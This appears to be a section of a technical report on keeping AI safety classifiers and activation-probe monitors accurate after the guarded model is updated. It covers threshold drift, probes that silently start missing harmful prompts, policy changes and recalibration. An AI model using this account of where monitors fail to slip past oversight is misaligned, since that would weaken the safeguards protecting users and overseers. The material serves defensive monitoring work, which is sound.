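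Published definitions of the same category don't always match. On the model cards, the category for specialised advice includes answers that call dangerous activities or objects safe, but the default policy text in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* omits this. An answer that says a heater is safe to leave under a blanket is a violation under the first definition but not the second, so people who relabel data need to know which one the operator intends.

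### Recording harms that the list leaves out

Adding a category takes less work if labellers have already recorded the harms that fit no existing one. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 samples that NVIDIA built this way. Its taxonomy began with 12 core categories plus "Other". Labellers who chose "Other" could pick from a list of further risks or describe and explain the harm in their own words. The researchers later sorted these entries into nine more categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and copyright violations.

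An operator who adds a category for malware can start with the "Other" entries, which people have already marked as harmful. The entries marked safe still need checking, because labellers may not have thought of malware as a harm. Ghosh and colleagues found that including the nine extra categories in their classifier's instructions also made its safe-or-unsafe verdicts more accurate on another developer's test data, which contained many such risks.

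The labellers could also mark an item "Needs Caution". An operator can treat these items as harmful or harmless, as with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, and so become stricter or more lenient without relabelling them. This works only if the new boundary between harmful and harmless falls within these uncertain cases.

About 74% of the labellers' judgements agreed. With that much disagreement, some labels would change if people relabelled the same text under the same policy. To separate this noise from the effect of a revision, an operator can have people label a sample twice, once under the old policy and once under the revised one, without showing them the earlier labels.

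### Harms that a more capable model makes possible

A taxonomy may also need revising because the guarded model has become more capable in some area. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

Anthropic's classifiers had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This is a step in designing gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The models did better than specialised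 protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

As described in the first section, a new model usually affects a request classifier only indirectly, through what users ask. The exception is when a new capability changes the correct label for a request. A question about modifying a viral shell may read exactly as it did a year earlier, but its correct label changes if the new model can give a useful answer and the old one couldn't. The operator can't find such cases by comparing old and new requests, so it has to test what the new model can do first and base the policy on the results.

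Anthropic's label also depends on which model would answer. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, handles it instead. A flag may therefore mean only that Fable 5 shouldn't answer the request. The label depends on the user too, since approved organisations can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

The cybersecurity category also grew. It covers finding a way to exploit a flaw, as well as other parts of an attack such as reconnaissance and moving from one computer to the next. Distillation is harder to label from text alone because a single request from someone copying the model may be an ordinary question. Labellers would probably need to see the account's other requests.

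At launch, all of the classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, even with the broad biology safeguards described in the first section. When Anthropic narrowed those safeguards in August 2026, it expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how to understand a symptom. The change seems to reflect a narrower definition of harm, although a higher threshold could have produced some of the 85% drop in biology blocks.

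Starting with a broad category saves labelling work. Labellers can more easily decide whether a question is about biology than whether it would help someone build a weapon, so they can produce the first set of labels quickly. When the company later narrows the category, they need to reread only the items already marked as biology.

The boundary for cybersecurity moved the other way. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after suspending it, a new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic also had a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models. After complaints, it made this safeguard visible to users and warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers (Fortune, 2026). These revisions all concerned the same guarded model, so an operator can't wait for the next model before reviewing its taxonomy.

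### Classifiers that read the policy

Frequent revisions would matter less if the classifier took the policy as an input. An ordinary classifier estimates P(y | x) and has to learn the policy from its training labels, whereas a policy-conditioned classifier estimates P(y | x, policy). Revising the policy then changes the input, and existing training labels stay correct because each is paired with the policy used to assign it.

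OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes a written policy from the operator along with the content, and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. DynaGuard, a research model from the same year, checks a conversation against a list of the operator's rules. It can give its verdict immediately or write an explanation first.

Llama Guard reads its categories at run time too. Inan and colleagues taught it to follow the list by changing the list during training. They randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate, which left its label unchanged. In other cases they removed every category the example violated and changed its label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the classifier couldn't memorise them. For version 2, Meta had a language model write alternative policies that would reverse an example's label.

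Training like this makes it easy to switch off a known category, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier can learn a new one from a description. *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, by celmore25, describes a user's attempt to apply two unusual rules to a banking chatbot, one banning politics and the other banning discussion of JP Morgan's competitors. When a customer asked about Goldman Sachs, the classifier still returned "safe".

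In its reply, Meta conceded that the classifier might not generalise well to rules so far from ordinary content moderation. The original rule gave a score of 0.020. A fuller rule that named Goldman Sachs as a competitor raised it to 0.148, and adding a note explaining why the conversation broke the rule raised it to 0.202, still far below the threshold of 0.5 used in Meta's tests. With the fuller rule, a threshold of 0.1 would have caught this message, though we can't tell from one example how many harmless messages it would flag. Meta also suggested fine-tuning, which is a form of retraining.

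Training a classifier on a wider range of rules may help it follow new policies. Ghosh and colleagues report that adding examples of chatbots that had to keep to certain topics helped theirs do so. Such examples are much closer to the bank's rules than a list of crimes is.

### Do image guards follow a changed policy?

One way to test whether a classifier follows its policy is to change the policy while keeping the item the same. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a picture of a naked body that a policy for a family service blocks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs this test with PolicyShiftBench, a set of 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. All but three of the images appear in both allowed and blocked cases.

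Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting, without judging it. The researchers took the majority vote on each fact, then applied fixed rules to turn the facts into labels. Each case combines seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the image is unsafe if any of them blocks it. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels reached the same answer as the label in 88% to 90% of cases.

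The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same image and kind of risk but opposite correct labels. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. One that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice and scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 25 on average. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
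|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Safety classifier | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | Safety classifier | 52.2% | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | Safety classifier | 53.4% | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Safety classifier | 50.8% | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Safety classifier | 51.6% | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | General model | 62.1% | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 74.2% | 50.6 |
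| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | Trained for changing policies | 78.1% | 72.1 |

The existing safety classifiers did worse than random guessing on the pairs, so they must usually have given the same verdict under both policies. This can be hard to see from an F1 score. For example, GuardReasoner-VL 3B had an F1 of 59.2, close to what a classifier would get by flagging every image.

Llama Guard 4's result needs a caveat because Meta's documentation warns that the model isn't designed to judge images on their own. By contrast, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained SafeGuard-VL-RL specifically to follow different policies, but it still scored only 4.0.

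Their paper also shows how training on a single policy can make a classifier ignore the policy it is given. They labelled 62 pairs of images under five policies, from one that allowed everything to one that banned even kissing. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model on one policy at a time. After training on the most permissive policy, it was right about every image under that policy but had an F1 score of 0 under the other four. This is an extreme case, since a model trained only on the label "safe" will naturally repeat it.

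The less extreme results are more useful to an operator. Training on a fairly conventional policy raised the F1 score for that policy from 70.9 to 73.7, but lowered the score for the strictest one from 70.3 to 58.4. Training on the strictest policy raised the score for that policy to 84.4 and did little damage to the others. Scores for the two most permissive policies fell only from 47.5 to 40.7 and from 20.6 to 19.2, although Piao and colleagues call this loss severe. So retraining on a new policy doesn't always ruin a classifier for other policies, but an operator who uses one classifier for several products should test it on all of them afterwards.

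PolicyShiftGuard did better because Song and colleagues trained it on pairs. Each pair has the same image under two policies, one that blocks it (q⁺) and one that allows it (q⁻). If s is the score for "unsafe" and m a required margin, the extra training loss is

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]).

The loss is zero once the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than the score under the permissive one. Since the image is the same, only the policy can produce that difference. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 76.9 with this loss and 59.2 without it. The researchers used 3,816 such examples, after 3,000 ordinary ones. Versions that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict did worse.

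PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell from 86.3% on policies like those in its main training data to 69.9% on 12 policies that the researchers had held back. On those 12, Gemini 3 Flash was 78.3% accurate with no special training, but it took about 6 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for PolicyShiftGuard. When a policy is unlike any in the small classifier's training data, an operator may have to choose between retraining the classifier and paying for a slower general model.

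PolicyShiftBench covers only images and policies written in English, so it doesn't test gpt-oss-safeguard or DynaGuard, which read text. An operator can test them in a similar way by collecting texts whose labels the revision reverses and having the classifier judge each one under both policies. That requires people to relabel some text, even if the classifier doesn't need retraining.

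## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

An activation probe reads numbers from inside the guarded model, which change with every update to the model's weights, even if the user types the same request and gets the same answer. A classifier that reads text, pictures or sound is affected by a new model only if that material changes.

### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state or activations, and revises that list in every layer. The length of the list is the model's hidden size. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

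s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b = w · h + b.

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b the constant and d the hidden size. The system flags the request if s reaches a threshold T. To find w and b, developers run labelled prompts through the guarded model, save the hidden states and fit a logistic regression.

Suppose the hidden state has three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights are (0.8, 0.3, −1) with a constant of −0.2. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. After the model is updated, the same prompt produces (2.3, −1, 0.2), and its score rises to 1.14. With a threshold of 1, the probe passed this prompt before the update and flags it afterwards.

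Probes add little computation because the guarded model already produces the hidden states they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

### Probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The cheap first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++, described in the first section, is a linear probe. It scores every token and keeps a running average, so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. If the average passes a limit, a text classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

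z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Combining the probe with a text classifier caught more attacks than using either alone. Two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's, which suggests that the probe picks up different signals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system increases compute by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

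A model update can disrupt both the routing to the text classifier and the final score. If the probe starts scoring everything too high, more traffic goes to the text classifier and the system uses more compute. If it scores everything too low, some harmful exchanges never reach the text classifier. The probe also supplies more than half of the final score, so its errors affect the verdict. Anthropic's production probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards, whereas the probe in the paper's earlier experiments read those of Claude Sonnet 4.

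Google DeepMind also uses probes to guard public versions of Gemini. Findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* informed these probes. In that paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their best arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. This made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error overlap.

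Their main difficulty was long prompts, which matters to an operator whose successor model accepts longer inputs. The test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 50 of those tokens contain the harmful request, a plain average gives them a weight of only 1 in 18,000. These are the error rates for several ways of combining the tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
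|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |

Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The ten-token windows did nearly as well after training on short prompts only. So an operator whose probe misses attacks in long prompts may be able to fix this by changing how the probe combines tokens, but would still have to train and test a new probe.

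### When the old probe still runs

A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, so it can't run on a model with a different hidden size. Shire and Kim had to leave the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 out of their study for this reason. Even when the hidden sizes match, a probe may not work on the new model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same hidden size and number of layers. Different companies trained these models separately, so there is no reason to expect the same position in their hidden states to hold the same information.

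The need to retrain is less obvious when the new model is an updated version of the old one. The probe runs without errors, and the new hidden states resemble the old ones, but the probe's scores may have changed.

Shire and Kim measured this in 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the old model's hidden states and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model and left everything else alone. The worst case was the rise to 15.12% reported in the first section. These are eight of the comparisons:

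| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, chat | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
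| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, which is why the first is 17.4 and not 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

Most of the first nine comparisons were between a base model and the chatbot trained from it, a change few operators make. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine comparisons were mostly updates from one chat model to another or single steps of training. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Still, in most of the updates that resemble an operator's, the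 threshold kept the false-positive rate between half and double its original value.

The update from Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2 is the most worrying because the probe began to miss most of the harmful prompts. Nobody complains about these misses, as users do when a filter blocks harmless requests. AUROC fell by only 0.004, so an operator who checked only that metric would have kept the probe unchanged. This happened in one of the 18 comparisons, and a single case is too few to estimate how common the problem is.

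A probe can also get worse on particular kinds of request while its overall false-positive rate stays fairly steady. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the probe's false-positive rate was 1.2 times as high as before, but it flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". An operator should test the probe on such prompts separately.

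### Why false alarms rise when the ranking holds

Shire and Kim trace most of the drift to two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Call them μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

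With μ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the update raises the mean by 0.5 standard deviations and widens the spread by 10%, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66 new standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-positive rate rises to about 4.8%.

Now suppose the harmful prompts' scores had a mean of 2.5 and the same spread as the harmless ones, and the update shifts and stretches all scores alike:

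| Change to all scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Spread grows by 10% | 1.7% | 65% | 0.96 |
| Shift up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 |
| Shift up by 0.5 and spread grows by 10% | 4.8% | 80% | 0.96 |
| Shift down by 0.5 | 0.2% | 37% | 0.96 |

AUROC stays the same in every row because the prompts keep their order. The false-positive rate changes by a larger factor than the true-positive rate because the threshold is far into the tail of the harmless scores, where there are so few prompts that a small shift makes a large relative difference.

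To test this explanation on real scores, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old harmless scores to match the new mean and spread, then computed the false-positive rate. The computed rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 90.5% of 63 comparisons across layers. Among the 22 comparisons where the true rate had really changed, the computed rate was that close in 77%, but in only 41% when they shifted the scores without stretching them. The calculation requires the new model's scores, so it can explain a change in the rate but can't predict one before the update.

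### Checking and re-setting the threshold without new labels

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the new model and measure the new mean and spread. Shire and Kim's check estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)].

It raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example G is 4.8, so the alarm would go off. Shire and Kim tried this and several alternatives on 156 comparisons across the models' layers:

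| Check | Harmful changes detected | Harmless changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

In this table, a change counts as harmful if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Counting the flags works about as well as the formula and is easier to explain, but it requires a large sample. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% rate means about 10 flags, and chance will sometimes produce 5 or 15. With 10,000 prompts, the expected number is 100, and a doubling would be clear.

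Similarity between the two models' hidden states is a poor guide to whether the classifier needs retraining. The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a common similarity measure where 1 means identical, yet the classifier's false-positive rate more than tripled.

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can use the same prompts to reset the threshold, as described in the first section. This restores the false-positive rate but may not restore the true-positive rate. When Mistral 7B changed from base to chat, the true-positive rate fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold. On a second dataset, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. The operator should therefore also run stored harmful prompts through the new model, which needs no new labels either.

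Live traffic is a risky substitute for stored prompts. An operator might set the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. But if harmful requests rise from 1% to 5% of traffic at the same time, that threshold will be too high. In Shire and Kim's simulation of this case on their main dataset, the true-positive rate fell to between 20% and 23%. All these methods assume that no attacker controls the update or can add prompts to the stored set.

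### Quantisation, fine-tuning and realignment

Operators often change a model without replacing it, for example by quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory) or fine-tuning it on their own data. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared the effects of these changes on probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B in 2,520 tests. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small extra matrices on top of the existing weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

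| Update | Tests | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same, and it apparently leaves the hidden states mostly intact too. The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal data, 36% for those that detect harmful requests, and 8% for those that tell XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones.

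These losses are in the ranking, so a new threshold can't repair them. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The 10-point figure is noisy because each test set had at most 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means only one or two false positives.

When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA, the median loss of AUROC was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They don't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the choice of layer, since Duan pooled results from six fixed layers and Shire and Kim used the layer where the probe had worked best. Duan also trained each probe on at most about 600 examples, while Shire and Kim used 3,200.

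The false-positive rate was less stable in their runs and depended on the training data. After 25 steps of training, it was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer with general instructions, but reached 21 times the target with a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. This was probably because safety training moved the hidden states of harmless prompts towards those the probe had learned to classify as harmful. Longer training did not make the problem worse, so an operator can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe. However, each dataset had only one training run.

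Duan's repair, called realignment, converts the new hidden states back into the old form. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that turns each new hidden state into approximately the old one. The old probe then computes

s = w · (A h_new) + b.

Of 216 tests, 111 involved a probe that needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70. This is a lenient standard, but typical results were much better. Probes for harmful requests scored between 0.954 and 0.958 after realignment, compared with 0.951 before the update.

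Realignment restores the ranking, but the old threshold may no longer give the target false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim kept the old threshold after realignment, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 18 comparisons with one way of fitting the matrix, and in 10 with another. The operator therefore has to choose a new threshold. Realignment also requires the old model's hidden states, so the operator should save them before retiring the model.

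### Carrying a probe to a different model

Bakker and Louizos try to make one probe work on models of different sizes. Their method describes each prompt by how close it is to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For a prompt x and anchors a₁ to a_k, the probe reads

R(x) = [θ(x, a₁), θ(x, a₂), …, θ(x, a_k)],

where θ is the angle between the two prompts' hidden states, joined end to end across all layers. With 600 anchors, R(x) has 600 numbers whatever the model's hidden size. The method relies on different models agreeing about which prompts are similar, even though they store that information differently. A new model needs only one pass over the anchors, without labels.

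In the safety tests, probes read a model's activations while it answered and predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would call the exchange unsafe. These are the AUROCs:

| Probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchor probe, trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchor probe from another model in the study | 0.864 | 0.836 |
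| Anchor probe moved to OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Anchor probe moved to Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Anchor probe moved to GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three rows are closest to an operator's situation, because the researchers chose each probe before testing it on the new model. The results range from useful to barely better than chance. The BeaverTails figures are unreliable because these models gave unsafe answers only 1.0% to 4.8% of the time, but the Toxic-chat figures show the same pattern. Losses were larger when the researchers measured how many unsafe exchanges the probe caught at a 10% false-positive rate.

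An operator with labelled prompts should do better by training an ordinary probe on the new model. Anchors are more useful when there are no labels, or as a temporary measure after a change such as Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. They may also help with smaller updates. When Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen2.5 models, anchor probes degraded less than ordinary ones under fine-tuning and quantisation. The operator would still need to check an anchor probe's threshold on the new model.

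### Does every update require retraining?

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* argues that a classifier that reads a model's embeddings must be retrained when the model changes. The paper reports that shifting the embeddings by 2% (a rotation of about 1 degree) cut a toxicity classifier's AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. If real model updates had this effect, the case for mandatory retraining would be very strong.

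But the researchers did not test an updated model. They added random noise to the embeddings of two Qwen models and called it drift. The noise was also much larger than the paper says. Each embedding has a length of 1, and the formula in the appendix adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of its 896 coordinates separately. The total length of the noise is therefore about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

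In a unit-length embedding with 896 dimensions, a coordinate has a typical size of 1/√896 ≈ 0.033, so noise of 0.02 per coordinate is about 60% as large as the coordinates themselves. Random noise in that many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. Turning it by 1 degree would take noise of roughly 0.0006 per coordinate.

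The researchers also tried adding one fixed vector to every embedding. At a size of 0.02, this vector does turn the embeddings by about 1 degree. But it adds nearly the same amount to every score, which should barely affect the ranking. Yet the paper reports AUROCs near 0.50 for every kind of drift at its largest size, and its formulas don't explain why. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the simulated drift may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

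By contrast, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes still worked on real successors. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by training the base model on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models' hidden states had rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, about as much as the noise would rotate an embedding. Yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the reasoning models, and between −0.006 and +0.027 for the chat models.

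The difference is probably that noise moves each prompt in its own random direction, whereas training moves similar prompts in similar ways. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and found that it had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In a simple geometric model, a turn of 30 degrees leaves a probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%, more than expected from their angles.

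The operating points of Tsatsos's probes shifted between the base models and the reasoning models. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, taken from another dataset, OR-Bench, on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. This agrees with Shire and Kim's finding that a probe can still rank inputs well after an update even if its old threshold no longer works.

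Retraining would have improved the ranking only a little in two studies. In Tsatsos's tests, a probe trained on the successor had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old probe. Across 16 of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the median gain was 0.002. Duan's results support retraining most strongly, because the old probes often lost much more and new ones recovered a median of 98% of the loss in 42 tests.

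So the evidence supports measuring a probe's error rates after every update, but not retraining it every time. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* warns that a classifier's confidence is a poor indicator of failure, and that warning still holds. When the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52%, its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

Retraining a probe also takes far fewer resources than retraining a text classifier. A label such as "harmful request" describes the prompt and usually stays correct when the model changes, so the operator can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and fit the logistic regression again. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their text classifiers' training data for a probe, and more data didn't help. For a probe that judges answers, the stored examples may no longer resemble what the new model writes, so some examples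 should come from that model.

An operator who has kept labelled prompts can train a new probe after each update and compare it with the old one on prompts that neither was trained on. The new probe needs its own threshold and the same tests as the old one.

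## Choosing between a new threshold, a new policy text and retraining

An operator can find the smallest repair that works by asking four questions in order:

1. Can the classifier read everything the successor takes in and puts out?
2. Do its labels still match the policy?
3. Does it still rank harmful items above harmless ones?
4. Is its threshold still right?

The order matters because each test relies on the earlier answers. The operator starts by listing the new model's inputs and outputs, including tool calls and any text that the software cuts off, because a classifier's errors can't be measured on pictures that never reach it. The operator then checks the labels, since outdated labels make an outdated classifier look accurate. Ranking is checked before the threshold because a new threshold can't separate items that the classifier scores alike.

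The replay test supplies the data for the last two questions if people label the successor's answers under the current policy. The operator should judge the ranking by the true-positive rate at the highest false-positive rate acceptable for the product, rather than by AUROC, which averages over many thresholds that no operator would use.

A classifier doesn't always need retraining when one of the first three questions gets a bad answer. The table lists the easiest repair to try for each kind of change, and what to do if it fails.

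| Change | Test | Smallest repair | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New writing style | Replay test | New threshold | Further training on the successor's answers |
| Harmful answers become rarer | Precision and both error rates | Corrected scores, higher threshold | Further training |
| Partial help replaces refusals | Error rates on partly helpful answers | New threshold | Further training with separate labels for refusal and harm |
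| New language | Verdicts on originals and on translations | Threshold for that language, or translation | Training on translated data |
| Visible reasoning traces | Error rates on whole traces | New instructions, or short windows with their own threshold | Training on traces |
| Tool calls | Simulated tasks with labelled calls | User's request and earlier calls added to the input | Training on agents' records |
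| Pictures, sound or video | People label from captions or transcripts alone | Captions or transcripts for the old classifier | A classifier with the right encoder |
| Revised policy | Same items under both policies | New policy text, if the classifier follows it | Relabelling and retraining |
| New weights under an activation probe | Stored prompts run through the new model | New threshold | A new probe |

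Some new models combine several of these changes. If a new agent also reads screenshots, the operator should adapt the classifier to screenshots before choosing a threshold, because a threshold chosen without them will need changing again.

### Resetting the threshold

To reset a text classifier's threshold, the operator runs the classifier on harmless answers from the new model, sorts the scores and picks the score that only the permitted share of answers reaches. If the classifier may flag 1% of harmless answers, the threshold for a sample of 10,000 is the hundredth-highest score. A limit of 0.1% requires about 100,000 answers for an equally reliable estimate.

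People only need to read the highest-scoring answers, because only those affect the threshold. They can start at the top of the sorted list, set aside the harmful answers, and stop at the hundredth harmless one. If 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful and most of those score highly, people would read about 200 answers. If they didn't set aside the harmful answers, the threshold would be too high, because many of the top-scoring answers are harmful.

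This procedure controls false alarms but reveals little about misses, because harmful answers with low scores never reach the readers. The operator still has to run the classifier on labelled harmful answers at the new threshold.

### Calibrating the scores

If the operator only needs to block a fixed share of harmless answers, the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. They do if the operator chooses the threshold by cost. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a harmful answer through and C_false the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is at least

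C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block anything with at least a 1% probability of being harmful. An overconfident classifier's scores don't match the true probabilities, so a threshold set at a score of 1% can be far from the right one.

Temperature scaling, introduced in the first section, turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75 if its constant T is 2, and leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged. It doesn't change how answers rank, so it can't help a classifier that no longer distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. It can also cause misses if the operator forgets to convert the threshold, because a threshold of 0.90 on the scaled scores corresponds to 0.988 on the old ones.

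Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator gives the classifier a blank input, divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a test by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 gave a blank exchange a 98.8% chance of being safe. An answer that it scores as 10% likely to be unsafe then gets

(0.10 / 0.012) / (0.10 / 0.012 + 0.90 / 0.988) ≈ 0.90.

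With two labels, this too leaves the ranking unchanged. At the usual 50% cut-off, it has the same effect as lowering Llama Guard 3's threshold to 1.2%, a drastic change to base on one blank input.

Liu and colleagues tried both methods. These are some of the average calibration errors, in percent, where lower is better:

| Classifier | Prompts: before | Temperature | Contextual | Answers: before | Temperature | Contextual |
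|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
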